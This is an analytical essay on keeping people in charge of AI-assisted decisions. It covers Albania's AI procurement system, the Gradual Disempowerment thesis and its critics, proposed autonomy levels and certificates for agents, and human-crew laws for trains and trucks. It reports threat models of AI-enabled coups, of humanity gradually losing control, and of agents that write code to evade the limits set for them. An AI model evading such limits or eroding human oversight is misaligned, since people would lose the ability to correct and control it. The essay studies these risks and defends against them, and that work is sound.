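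A more demanding version holds that the reasons should come from someone who lives under the same laws and circumstances as the citizen. Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argued in 2019, mainly about criminal justice, that anyone who judges should in principle be open to the same judgment. A judge who sentences a burglar is subject to the same criminal law, while software is not. This is a serious reason to keep human judges, but it is weak for contract awards, where the loser is usually a company and the official will never bid for a road contract. The argument is stronger for earlier decisions, such as whether Albania should spend its money on a bypass or a cancer ward, which should be made by people who drive, fall ill and pay taxes.

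In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq examines four possible grounds for such a right: accuracy across the population, the individual's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, the quality of the reasoning, and harm to others. He finds that none supports a general right to have a person decide. He would instead give people a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. If a calibrated system gives each of 1,000 bids a 20% risk of fraud, about 200 should turn out to be fraudulent.

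Huq's comparison with real human decisions is useful, and I see no objection in principle to applying it to tender awards. But calibration requires knowing which past contracts were corrupt, which we learn from prosecutors and courts. If they missed the most skilful offenders, a system trained on their findings would rate those offenders as safe. Albania wants the software because its institutions have missed corruption, so it may find the software especially hard to test. Huq also writes about decisions on particular cases, while a minister decides what the rules should be. A choice between a road and a hospital can't be calibrated in the same way, because there is no record of correct answers.

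### Refusing an order

An office-holder can also refuse an order. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating Watergate. The attorney general and his deputy both refused and left office. A third official carried out the order, but the public learned from the refusals that something was wrong.

The best argument against fully automated procurement may be that it removes officials who could resist corrupt instructions, which often come from above. If a minister tells an official to favour a friend's company, the official can refuse, go to a prosecutor or testify later. If the minister's staff can edit the software's instructions instead, the company wins as soon as they do so, and there may be no witness. The argument also applies beyond procurement, because governments need officials' cooperation for far more than contracts.

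However, officials also refuse good orders. A local official might ignore an elected government's instruction to open tenders to foreign firms because she prefers her usual suppliers. Criminal groups can also threaten an honest official, but not a program. Engineers can lock the criteria once a tender opens and publish a log of every change, which gives some of the protection that comes from officials refusing bad orders. That would expose someone who altered the criteria's weights halfway through. It would not help if the order was improper from the start, for instance to build the bypass past a minister's own land, because only a person who understood the order could object to it.

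### An adviser with a human signatory

If Diella only analyses bids and an official makes the award, as the Constitutional Court's principles imply, most of the objections seem to be answered. The official can be held accountable, give reasons and refuse. These safeguards fail if the official ends up approving Diella's analysis without scrutiny, as reviewers with too many files do. Procurement adds a difficulty that could arise even if the official has plenty of time.

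The government has told the public that the system is incorruptible. Suppose it recommends firm A to build a bypass, but the official who signs the contract has seen cracked concrete at A's last site and prefers firm B. If she chooses B, anyone who learns that she departed from the recommendation will suspect a bribe. Signing for A is safe for her even if the bypass later crumbles. The better the system's reputation, the riskier it becomes for officials to disagree with it honestly, so its recommendations could end up deciding most tenders even if it holds no office. In 2025 Diella was a minister in name only, but its successors may gain this power without being made ministers.

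The same suspicion also deters the official who really has taken money from B, since she would leave a record each time she overrode the software. Defenders of the system can fairly say that this is its purpose. Whether the deterrence is worthwhile depends on how many overrides are honest. It probably is in an office where firms buy most of the overrides, even though a few good ones are lost, but probably isn't in a competent office.

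Some of the loss could be avoided if officials scored the bids before seeing the AI's analysis and an independent auditor, rather than their own superior, examined any large disagreement. An official with good reasons for disagreeing could explain them to the auditor, and a bribed one would still attract attention. As in the benefits agency, this saves little labour, but Rama's original argument was about corruption, not salaries.

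The purchasing operator would need staff who can assess a road design or a hospital scanner themselves. According to the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, the United Nations Office for Project Services has agreed to support the operator and strengthen its capacity for six months.

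## The 2025 research on gradual disempowerment and its proposals

Albania's procurement plans would take one task away from officials in one country. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) consider what would happen if most institutions did something similar for ordinary reasons such as cost or speed. Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people in many small steps, without a sudden takeover. Jan Kulveit, of Charles University in Prague, and his five co-authors published the paper online in January 2025. A shorter version, *Position* (2025), appeared that July in the proceedings of ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. Its subtitle states that humanity faces existential risk from this process.

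Most earlier research on catastrophic AI risk dealt with people misusing AI or AI systems turning against people. Gradual disempowerment requires neither, because people could lose control of their institutions even if every AI system did what its owner asked.

### Six claims

Kulveit and colleagues build their argument from six claims:

1. Economies, states and other large systems currently give people much of what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
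2. People keep these systems in line partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on human labour and thought, so they have to serve people to some extent in order to function.
3. If the systems need people less, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Some of these systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
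5. The systems affect one another. A company that grows rich by replacing its staff can spend the money on lobbying against laws that would protect other workers.
6. If several systems drift away from people together, people could end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and eventually unable to support themselves.

The argument rests mainly on the idea that institutions serve people because they depend on people. Kulveit and colleagues call this implicit alignment, where "alignment" means how far a system satisfies what people want, whether or not what they want is just. Implicit alignment is easy to overlook because every society so far has relied on it.

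A government funded by taxes on wages has a financial reason to keep people healthy, educated and willing to pay. If most of its revenue came instead from companies whose AI does the work, it could close a teacher-training college without losing future revenue. Ministers who wanted to keep the college might still succeed, but they would have to defend it on other grounds and without the finance ministry's support.

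Governments also need people to carry weapons for them. A ruler who treats the population too badly risks a coup by an army drawn from that population, and individual soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Autonomous weapons would fire when ordered, and better surveillance could stop the crowd from forming. In 2025, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined a related danger, AI-enabled coups, in which a small group uses AI to seize power. Even without a plot, a government that replaced its soldiers only to save money and lives would remove the people who might have refused to fire.

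The closest thing to real evidence comes from rentier states, which live largely on income such as oil revenue and so need less from their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues write that people take less part in politics where the state does not tax them, and that rulers can use the income to keep elites and the army loyal. However, Norway was a settled democracy before it found oil and remains one, so dependence on taxpayers cannot be the only thing that keeps a government responsive. But rentier governments still need soldiers and clerks, whom AI might replace too, so AI could weaken citizens' influence more than oil has.

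In the economy, people matter as workers and as customers. Pay for labour has made up about 60% of US GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Someone can buy a coffee because she has earned money, and growers, shippers and baristas supply it to earn money themselves. If AI does most of the work, customers who live on wages will have less influence over what companies produce. In a simplified model in the paper, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so a government watching wages for signs of trouble could see none until late in the process.

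The paper's account of culture is more speculative. Ideas have always depended on people to survive and spread, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems that could produce and spread ideas by themselves would remove that limit. The paper's example is Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile persona that surfaced in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users shared their conversations with it, later models learned from those posts, and models from other companies could then imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting. But as the paper concedes, Sydney did little harm, and it was people who made it famous.

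Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may grow richer while their share of influence shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates having little influence now from having permanently lost any realistic way to regain it. Only a permanent loss would justify calling gradual disempowerment an existential catastrophe. Permanent loss is also harder to establish, since people have often won back lost rights.

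One institution might correct another. If people lose their wages to AI, for example, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues reply that this shifts the burden onto the state. People who used to fund the government would depend on it for their income, so it would have more power over them and less reason to listen to them. This is a good reason to design such payments carefully, but people with no income at all would have even less influence.

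### Measuring human influence

Kulveit and colleagues want governments and researchers to be able to detect disempowerment before trying to stop it. For the economy, they suggest tracking AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes, and how much AI systems spend without supervision. For culture, they suggest tracking how much widely consumed content people still create. Political measures could include AI's role in lawmaking and the security services. They could also include the complexity of legislation, which would help show whether people can still follow it.

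Counting corporate decisions would have the same problem as counting signatures in the benefits agency. If a board votes to close a factory after reading an AI system's analysis, the minutes record a human decision. Even a count of how often the board follows the system's advice would not show whether its members had thought about it. Unsupervised spending is probably easier to measure, because payments leave records.

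*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI chatbots, gives another reason to doubt head counts. It predicts that people working alone will compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with autonomous agents. Such teams could win because they are more efficient, even if their output reflects human values less well. Important work would then drift away from those values while people still held the jobs. The study does not treat deferring to AI as harmful in itself, so a useful measure would have to distinguish people who sensibly take advice from people who have stopped using their own judgment.

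A legislature would also have to decide what happens when a measure reaches a certain value. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* represents effective human agency on a scale from 0 to 1, but placing a society on that scale means judging which forms of influence matter and whose interests count. Kulveit and colleagues list the critical thresholds among their open research questions.

### Mandatory oversight and autonomy limits

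To prevent AI from gaining too much influence, Kulveit and colleagues suggest that regulators require human oversight of critical decisions, limit AI's autonomy in specific domains, and restrict its ownership of assets and participation in markets.

Mandatory oversight is the closest of these to Article 14 of the AI Act, and it can fail for the same reason, because reviewers with too many files stop reading them. Singapore's government tried to address this in January 2026, when it launched guidance from IMDA, its infocomm and media regulator, for organisations that use AI agents (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). The guidance advises organisations to require a person's approval at significant checkpoints, such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions, and to audit regularly whether the human oversight still works.

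In the benefits agency, an agent could then collect documents freely but would need approval to refuse a claim. Fewer approvals would leave officials more time for each one, and regular audits could expose an official who approves everything. But this is guidance that lets each organisation choose its own checkpoints, so an agency could follow it and still place them badly.

A limit on autonomy needs a way to say how autonomous an agent is. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. They describe five levels by the role the user plays. In the benefits agency, the levels might look like this:

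| Level | User's role | How a claim might proceed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The official works through the claim and asks the agent to summarise a document. |
| 2 | Collaborator | The agent checks payroll records while the official interviews the claimant, and she can take over its part at any time. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks the official for her view on, say, an unusual family situation. |
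| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone and contacts the official only if it gets stuck or needs her to sign off a refusal. |
| 5 | Observer | The agent decides the claim. The official can read its log and shut it down. |

A law could use this scale to allow level 4 for routine renewals and no more than level 2 for refusing disability benefit. Feng and colleagues treat the level as a design decision separate from the agent's abilities, because a very capable agent can still ask before every step. But *Defining AI Agents* (2026), which compares published scales, includes one by Morris and colleagues that links greater autonomy to progress towards artificial general intelligence. If autonomy is a design decision, a regulator can require developers to choose a different level without holding back the technology, which would not be possible if autonomy simply followed from ability.

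Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body issue "autonomy certificates" stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate with given tools in a given environment. The developer would submit the agent with evidence that it stays within that level, and the body would run its own tests. The developer would have to renew the certificate if it later gave the agent access to a payment system, for example.

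Such a certificate would not by itself keep people in charge. The framework allows the user to be another AI system, so an agent certified at level 4 could get its approvals from a second program unless the law required a human approver. The proposed autonomy test can also fail to distinguish restraint from incompetence. The evaluator first runs the agent alone, then adds user involvement until the agent succeeds, and sets the level by how much involvement it needed. An agent that always waits for permission would receive a low level, but so might one that never asks and often fails.

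*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for classifying the risks of agents that organisations build for themselves, adopts the scale's five levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones. It cites the levels of driving automation as an example of a scale that can serve as a basis for regulation.

### A ban on full autonomy

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, would go further than setting a limit for each domain. They also use a scale, but theirs measures how much of the program the AI model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. Higher up, the model chooses between steps or decides which tools to use. At the top, a fully autonomous agent can write and run its own code beyond the constraints its developers set.

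The two scales can give very different results for the same system. A program that only sorts emails into two folders, but runs all night with nobody able to intervene except by switching it off, would be near the bottom of Mitchell and colleagues' scale and at level 5 on Feng and colleagues'. If a law banned "full autonomy" without choosing between these meanings, developers would not know which systems it covered.

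Mitchell and colleagues collected claims about the benefits and harms of agents from research, product material, industry surveys and news reports, and considered how each changes as an agent gains control. They found that risks to privacy, safety and security grow with autonomy, while both benefits and risks can grow for efficiency and assistance to the user. They conclude that full autonomy has no clear benefit and many foreseeable harms, chiefly because an agent that writes its own code might get around the limits people set for it. Their method identifies which dangers grow, but not how often they occur or whether a particular agent does more good than harm.

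Supporters of full autonomy argue that it could help people understand human intelligence and make up for human errors. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should keep some control even over artificial general intelligence. Feng and colleagues accept that the risks of a level 5 agent may outweigh its benefits in most cases, but think such an agent might be justified in a sealed environment or where human intervention demonstrably makes the results worse.

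That last exception makes sense if the only aim is good results, since the experiments on human-AI combinations found that people often worsen the performance of an AI that outperforms them. It makes much less sense if the aim is to preserve human influence, because the rule would stop requiring people once machines surpassed them, which is when Kulveit and colleagues expect people to start losing influence over institutions.

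### Restrictions on ownership

Restricting ownership by AI systems would address a slow shift in wealth that occurs if they reinvest more of their returns than people do. Suppose people own 90% of all capital and AI systems hold the other 10% through some legal form. All capital earns 10% a year. The AI systems reinvest everything, while people spend 40% of their returns. After 50 years people would be about 18 times as rich, but their share of all capital would have fallen to 59%, and after a century it would be 18%. Nobody would have taken anything from them, and by most measures they would be thriving. If the law allowed only people to own capital, all of this growth would belong to them.

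But a person can own something without controlling it. A woman who owns a company might leave every decision to the AI that runs it, vote her shares as it advises, and collect the dividend. A law denying AI legal personhood would stop the system from holding a bank account in its own name, but wouldn't affect this arrangement, because every asset already has a human owner. A ban on AI trading would face a similar difficulty if a person formally placed each order. Kulveit and colleagues also worry that some AI systems may "effectively own themselves".

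*How to Count AIs* (2026), by contrast, proposes giving AI agents a corporate form, the "A-corp", with human owners and its own assets, to help solve the problem of liability for what agents do. This would meet part of the EESC's objection to legal personality, since a victim could claim against the company's assets, but could recover no more than those assets were worth.

*How to Count AIs* acknowledges the worry that A-corps could hasten gradual disempowerment by letting AIs control a large part of the economy. It replies that the returns from automating human labour will go somewhere in any case, and that some kinds of disempowerment will need political remedies. This is true, but the choice of legal form helps determine where the returns go. *How to Count AIs* also points out that a human owner would not readily let an AI spend the company's assets on its own goals. That check is useful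 only while the owner is paying attention, which the woman in the example is not doing.

### Taxes and AI delegates

Kulveit and colleagues suggest a progressive tax on revenue from AI, to give money to people and to subsidise human participation in key sectors. *Position* (2026) proposes a tax on tokens, the small units of text that AI models process, and cites gradual disempowerment as one reason. It argues that legislatures should pass the tax before governments lose all incentive to look after their citizens.

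The tax would help replace lost wages, but it would also make the government rely on revenue from AI, much like the rentier states cited as a warning in the proposal. How much this matters depends on who controls the money. If parliament sets the payment every year, people depend on its goodwill. A fund in which every citizen owned shares would be harder to take away, although a state that no longer needed its citizens might still do it.

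A subsidy for participation is meant instead to keep people in positions where their judgment matters. For example, a government might pay hospitals to employ human diagnosticians. A law that requires a human crew has a similar purpose, but the operator pays.

Other proposals would strengthen people's influence instead of restraining AI. They include making democratic processes faster and more representative, and requiring AI output in law and science to be understandable to people. Kulveit and colleagues warn that giving voters more direct power would not necessarily help, because AI may also shape what voters believe.

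They also suggest AI delegates, systems that would argue for a person's interests and keep up with negotiations too fast for her to follow. A tenant's delegate might bargain with her landlord's software over the rent. She would be in command of the delegate if she set its aims, understood what it had agreed to and could dismiss it. If she couldn't follow the negotiation, she would have to rely on the delegate's own report that it got her a good deal. Another question is who configures the delegates, which Albania also faces with the 83 assistants it plans for members of parliament.

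### Why the limits are stopgaps

Kulveit and colleagues expect measures that limit AI's influence to "serve mostly as stopgaps". Such limits often sacrifice value, and the more they sacrifice, the more a company gains by evading them. It might, for instance, keep a person's name on decisions it has in practice handed to AI. Limits are also much less effective if only some countries adopt them. If those countries forgo AI's economic benefits to protect their people's influence, the most powerful economies may be those where people have the least influence.

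A state gives up little by keeping a person in charge of nuclear launches. But a country that keeps people in factories and ministries that could run more cheaply without them loses output relative to its rivals every year that they don't do the same.

Stopgaps may still be worth having if someone uses the extra time they provide. Kulveit and colleagues want research into "ecosystem alignment", meaning how to keep a whole society of people, institutions and AI systems serving human values. They say nobody yet has a compelling vision of such a society or a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

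### Ownership and votes

One objection to the thesis is that people who stop working can still own things and vote. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians in many democracies court them because they vote in large numbers. Shareholders can live well on income from companies they have never worked for.

Kulveit and colleagues accept that people may stay rich in this way, but doubt that they would keep their influence. They cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which owned much of the country's capital when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs. The example is better evidence for relative than for absolute disempowerment, because many of those families stayed wealthy for generations. The entrepreneurs who displaced them were also human and needed workers.

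Kulveit and colleagues think elections might continue while politicians increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. A government that no longer needed its citizens would also lose less by taking away their rights. Pensioners may be a misleading comparison for such citizens, because they live among workers who expect to retire one day and whom the government still needs.

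Even so, votes probably matter more than the thesis allows, at least early on. While voters still have influence, they can use it to write protections into law, as the token-tax proposal recommends. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also notes that dependence on AI does not necessarily lead to disempowerment, so there is a period in which voters' choices matter.

### Work that machines could do

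A different objection, this time to the proposed remedies, is that subsidising people to do unnecessary work would give them no leverage. Miners in a country that runs on coal have leverage because their strike can cut off the electricity. If a government subsidises ten thousand people to check documents that software has already checked correctly, their strike will inconvenience nobody. The work would give them an income and perhaps some dignity, but a future finance minister would see the subsidy as an easy saving.

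This objection holds for much subsidised work, but not for positions that control whether something happens. The officers who must turn keys before a missile can launch do very little work, yet they can stop the launch by refusing. An official who must approve each refusal of benefits can have similar leverage. Human participation can therefore preserve influence even when it adds nothing to output, provided that an action requires people's approval and they are free to withhold it.

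An official whose approval the law requires has less leverage than coal miners do. Miners can stop coal production whatever the law says, but the official's power comes from a rule that the government she is supposed to check may be able to repeal. Her position would be more secure if courts, legislators and voters would defend the rule, so reserving one function for humans may depend on people keeping influence elsewhere.

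### AI that is loyal to people

In comments on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post about the paper, readers argued that AI systems that faithfully served human interests might prevent the outcome Kulveit and colleagues fear. They had in mind corrigible AI, meaning a system that acts as part of a larger agent, such as the person it represents, rather than as a separate agent. If everyone had such a representative, it could warn them that they were losing influence and help them respond. One reader noted that Kulveit and colleagues disagree, but he was unsure whether they doubted that everyone would get such a system or that it would be enough if everyone did.

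Both doubts have some basis. A government might keep the most capable models for itself and leave citizens with weaker ones. Loyalty to individual users also does not remove competition between them. A manager's loyal AI will help her cut staff if she wants to, and her competitor's will do the same. The workers' systems could explain accurately what was happening, but that would not give the workers bargaining power.

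*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) compares the gradual disempowerment thesis with work by Bales, who in 2024 described three ways AI could disempower people. It might dominate them, weaken their power to get what they want, or play the key role in determining humanity's future. Loyalty should prevent AI from dominating people, but loyal AI could still come to determine most of what happens, simply because people keep handing it decisions.

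Loyal AI might help most with coordination. Workers, companies or countries that all want to keep people in charge may not agree on how to do it, or may not trust one another. Capable assistants could help them find terms they can all accept and notice breaches. Kulveit and colleagues recommend investing in forecasting and in tools for collective bargaining. Such tools would make agreement more likely, though a country that gained from staying out could still refuse to sign.

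### Whether people would resist

Evidence for the thesis is thin, partly because no state or economy has ever done without human labour. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post about *Gradual Disempowerment* wanted more concrete scenarios and more empirical support of the kind that rentier states provide. The complaint is fair, and it applies even more to numerical estimates such as Andrew Critch's, which the paper quotes. In 2024 Critch wrote that he saw a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI in a way that led to human extinction.

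Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues more broadly in *Why do we need social singularity?* that Kulveit and colleagues treat technology as the force that drives society and leave out people's ability to organise and fight back. He says they describe feedback that speeds up the loss of influence, but none that slows it down. He borrows an image from *War and Technology* by the historian Alex Roland, in which technology opens a door and people decide whether to go through it.

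Jedlička also argues that expectations can change events before AI does. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, even if it was sound. Similarly, people who expect AI to take their jobs might demand bans or bring down governments while the technology is still too weak to replace them. He calls a social break caused by the expected arrival of very advanced AI a "social singularity". On this view, open conflict and reversals are more likely than a slow slide that nobody resists, and countries may go in different directions.

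The criticism is partly unfair, since Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and coordinate. They answer "not necessarily", because companies that profit from automation can use their wealth to influence governments and public opinion, and they list interventions they think could still work. But they say much more about the pressures towards automation than about the unions, parties and courts that might slow it, so Jedlička is right that their scenario is only one of several. Resistance would not always help, either, as a government that feared unrest might automate its police sooner.

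Another criticism, made in *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is that the framework presupposes institutions that now serve people well enough to correct their own mistakes. If they already do this badly, proposals that rely on them, such as new regulation, may fail from the start. Kulveit and colleagues claim only that present systems are "fairly aligned", which allows for serious failures, but their remedies need regulators who can resist the companies they regulate.

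The same post summarises *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), in which Subramanyam Sahoo extends the thesis. He argues that people hand more work to AI because it is more efficient, their abilities then decline, and resistance becomes increasingly impossible. If he is right, the opposition Jedlička expects would have to come early. A strike by the benefits agency's assessors would stop claims being processed today, but would achieve little once the agency could manage without them.

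## Laws that require a human crew

Kulveit and colleagues suggest subsidizing human participation, which would make taxpayers pay for it. Transport laws have long made operators pay instead, through human-participation requirements, rules that people must take part in an activity whether or not their work is technically needed. American rules on trains, trucks and petrol stations show what these requirements cost and why some last longer than others.

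### Two people on a train

American trains had crews of about five in the 1960s and two by the 1990s. The engineer drives, and the conductor leads the crew, keeps track of the cars, talks to dispatchers and deals with breakdowns, according to the Eleventh Circuit's ruling in *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026). A growing number of railways run some trains with only an engineer.

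In July 2013 a crude-oil train with a one-person crew derailed in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, and the explosions and fires killed 47 people. The engineer had parked it on a slope for the night without setting enough hand brakes, and it rolled into the town. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates rail safety in the United States, proposed a two-person crew minimum in 2016. It withdrew the proposal in 2019 because its accident data did not show that one-person trains were less safe, and it tried to stop states from setting their own minimums. A federal appeals court set aside the withdrawal in 2021. The FRA later issued a new two-person rule, which took effect in June 2024.

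Rail unions had campaigned for the rule, and more than 98.5% of some 13,500 public comments supported it. Reuters' *Les compagnies ferroviaires américaines de fret voient leur recours rejeté* also notes that rail safety came under closer scrutiny after a train carrying toxic chemicals derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, in 2023. That train had three people aboard, so the accident is poor evidence for requiring a second crew member.

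The rule has wide exceptions:

- Small and regional railways that had run one-person trains for at least two years may continue, even with hazardous cargo, if they notify the agency.
- They may also start new one-person trains after giving notice, provided the trains do not carry certain types or quantities of hazardous material.
- The largest railways need the agency's approval. They must submit a risk assessment showing that one person would be "as safe or safer" than two, the public has 60 days to comment, and an approved railway must report on safety every year.

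The rule does not make the conductor's job a reserved function, because the last exception lets a railway with good enough technology apply, at least in principle, to remove the conductor.

### What the second person costs

The Federal Railroad Administration estimated in *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements* (2024) that the rule would cost $6.6 million over ten years after discounting, or about $945,000 a year. Two-thirds of that is for alerters, devices that sound an alarm and then brake the train if the engineer stops touching the controls. The rest is mostly paperwork. The agency did not put a value on the benefits because it lacked the data.

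The estimate includes no wages for second crew members. If a conductor costs $130,000 a year in pay and benefits, $945,000 would employ about seven of them. The agency left these wages out because the largest railways already run with two people, so it reasoned that requiring them to do so would cost them nothing. Vantuono, in *FRA Crew Size Rule*, a critical article in the trade magazine *Railway Age*, agrees that labour agreements have kept these railways from using smaller crews.

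The railways replied that the rule's largest cost was the savings they would lose by not switching to one-person crews. The size of that cost depends on what would happen without the rule. If the unions could have kept two people on trains through bargaining, the rule adds little cost and little safety on the big railways. If they could not, it may add safety, but it also adds thousands of salaries. The agency therefore can hardly count a large benefit from second crew members without also counting their pay.

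However, a railway that gets approval can still make the savings. The agency evidently expected some applications, since it budgeted about $561,000 over ten years for risk assessments and approvals at the largest railways. The railways called the standard "virtually impossible to satisfy in practice", and Vantuono also thinks the rule makes switching extremely difficult. If they are right, the agency's estimate is much too low.

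The clearest benefit the agency described comes from the alerter, a device that can stop the train if an engineer working alone collapses. Small railways that use the exceptions must therefore fit alerters, at about $20,000 each. This requirement probably improves safety whether or not two-person crews are safer than one-person crews.

### Long trains and a divided court

Six railways and two trade associations challenged the rule. On 11 August 2026 a panel of the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld it by two votes to one.

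The agency had pointed to trends, including freight trains nearly three miles long and a 41% rise between 2013 and 2022 in the rate of accidents caused by human error. It cited research on how engineers and conductors share mental work. It also noted that a new automatic braking system was unreliable and did not do all of a conductor's job. Finally, it relied on accounts from railway workers. One former engineer described a small child on the track who did not react to the horn or the bell. The conductor ran out onto the front of the locomotive to wave the child away, and the engineer credited him with saving the child's life.

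That story shows what a second person can do, but nobody knows how often a second person helps in this way or how often one distracts the first. The accident trend is weaker evidence because most trains had two people aboard throughout those years, so one-person crews can hardly explain the increase. The agency cited the increase as a reason for caution about any further change, which is reasonable but would justify caution about many other things too.

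Judge Elizabeth Branch, dissenting, objected that the Federal Railroad Administration had reversed itself on largely the same evidence it had found insufficient in 2019. She noted that the Canadian investigators could not conclude that having only one crew member had contributed to the Lac-Mégantic disaster. The agency has a partial answer, that a second person is not shown to be useless if they also fail to set enough brakes, but this is not evidence that one would have helped.

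The majority held that the law lets the agency act on reasonable predictions without waiting for statistics, particularly since major rail accidents are rare and can be catastrophic. It did not find that two-person crews are safer, but it noted that the railways had no evidence that crew size doesn't affect safety. The National Taxpayers Union complains in *Eleventh Circuit Upholds “Full Crew” Railroad Regulation, 2-1* that the agency did by regulation what Congress had refused to do by statute. A regulation is less secure than a statute, because a later administration can start a procedure to repeal it.

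So far the Trump administration has defended this Biden-era rule, and the engineers' union, BLET, gave the administration "full credit" for the victory. The conductors' union, SMART-TD, had also joined the case to defend the rule. A crew rule has organised defenders because it protects union members' jobs. Such defenders are harder to find for a rule that, say, an official should read a file carefully. Curley (2026) reports in *Rail Industry Wants Full 11th Circ. To Review FRA Rule* that industry groups have asked all the court's judges to rehear the case. The rule remains in force for now.

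### California's driverless trucks

During the rail rulemaking, the railways submitted a study warning that automation could give trucks a labour-cost advantage over trains. California's legislature tried to require a person in automated trucks as well.

California's Assembly Bill 316 of 2023 would have required a human safety operator in any self-driving vehicle of more than 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) for at least five years. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom kills driverless truck safety bill, says he trusts the DMV* (2023) reports that the Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers, sponsored the bill and highway safety groups supported it. Technology companies and chambers of commerce opposed it. Transport Topics' *Newsom Vetoes Bill Requiring Human in Autonomous Trucks* gives the votes as 69 to 4 in the Assembly and 36 to 2 in the Senate, both well over the two-thirds needed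 to override a veto. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, and the legislature did not override him.

Supporters cited both safety and jobs. The head of the California Labor Federation called driverless trucks dangerous and, as Fortune (2023) reports, estimated that removing drivers would eliminate a quarter of a million jobs in the state. That estimate assumes every driver is removed, so it doesn't measure how many jobs the bill would have saved in five years.

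Newsom (2023), in *AB 316 Veto Message*, argued that the Department of Motor Vehicles could already suspend or revoke permits and was preparing rules for heavy vehicles with public participation. He did not argue that driverless trucks were safe. The dispute was therefore also about who is in command, since the legislature wanted to set the condition itself and the governor wanted to leave it to an agency whose director he appoints. Safety+Health's *California governor vetoes bill banning driverless trucks* reports that the bill would have barred the agency from considering permits until 2029.

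The legislature passed a nearly identical bill, AB 2286, in 2024, this time by 70 to 1 in the Assembly. According to a summary by the California Air Resources Board, the bill would also have required, if the legislature funded it, a report on how heavy autonomous vehicles affected public safety and employment. The report might have given both sides the evidence they lacked.

Newsom vetoed that bill as well. In the Office of the Governor of California's *AB 2286 Veto Message* (2024), he pointed out that 35 jurisdictions had authorised testing of heavy autonomous vehicles and that California was the only state actively prohibiting them. Trucks, Parts, Service's *California governor again spikes driverless truck ban* (2024) quotes him rejecting the idea that the state must choose between protecting workers and encouraging innovation. This avoids the hard question, because the point of a driverless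 truck is to save the driver's wages. A state can retrain or compensate drivers, but it can't keep them in the cab and also let companies save those wages.

After the vetoes, California's existing regulations still kept driverless trucks off the state's roads. The DMV was drafting new regulations that, according to Safety+Health, would have limited heavy autonomous vehicles to roads with speed limits of at least 50 miles per hour. The vetoed bills would instead have required a person in the vehicle.

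The bills and the rail rule had similar backers and safety arguments. The rail rule mostly required railways to continue what they already did, and it made exceptions for the small ones that didn't. The bills would have taken away the product that truck companies were trying to sell, at least in California, and the companies could easily threaten to build it in Texas.

### Who pumps the petrol

New Jersey has banned drivers from filling their own tanks since 1949, and Oregon introduced a similar ban in 1951 that it has since lifted. By the usual account, New Jersey's ban began with a station owner in Hackensack who let customers pump their own petrol and charged about three cents a gallon less. His competitors persuaded the legislature to stop him. The official reasons included fire and toxic fumes, but nearly every other state has allowed self-service for decades and has not considered the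 fires serious enough to require attendants again.

Economists have generally estimated that the bans raised prices by a few cents a gallon. The effect must vary with how busy a station is. An attendant who costs $20 an hour adds five cents a gallon at a station that sells 400 gallons an hour and 40 cents at a rural station that sells 50. The rural station may also struggle to find anyone to work at night.

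Oregon first exempted its rural counties from its ban on self-service petrol. It also suspended the ban during emergencies, including the pandemic, which gave city drivers some practice at pumping their own fuel. In 2023 it let stations across the state offer self-service, though in the more populous counties at least half of the pumps must still have an attendant, and stations must charge the same price for both. New Jersey has kept its ban through repeated attempts at repeal. For decades its fuel taxes were among the lowest in the country, so petrol was cheap even with an attendant, and drivers had little reason to notice what the attendant cost.

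An inspector can see from across the street whether a station follows New Jersey's rule that attendants must pump gas. The rule protects little beyond the job itself, because the attendant decides almost nothing. The customer chooses the fuel and the amount, though the attendant can refuse to serve someone who is smoking. Having attendants gives people no more say over the fuel industry than they would have at an Oregon station without them.

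### Counting heads

A conductor has much more authority than an attendant. She leads the crew and can apply the emergency brake. But the FRA's rule mainly ensures that she is on the train. The agency treats a train as having a one-person crew if only the engineer travels on it, even if the railway has assigned a conductor who helps from the ground. The second person does not have to sit in the cab, provided she and the engineer can communicate directly. A railway could therefore comply with an inattentive conductor in the second locomotive but not with an experienced one in a nearby van.

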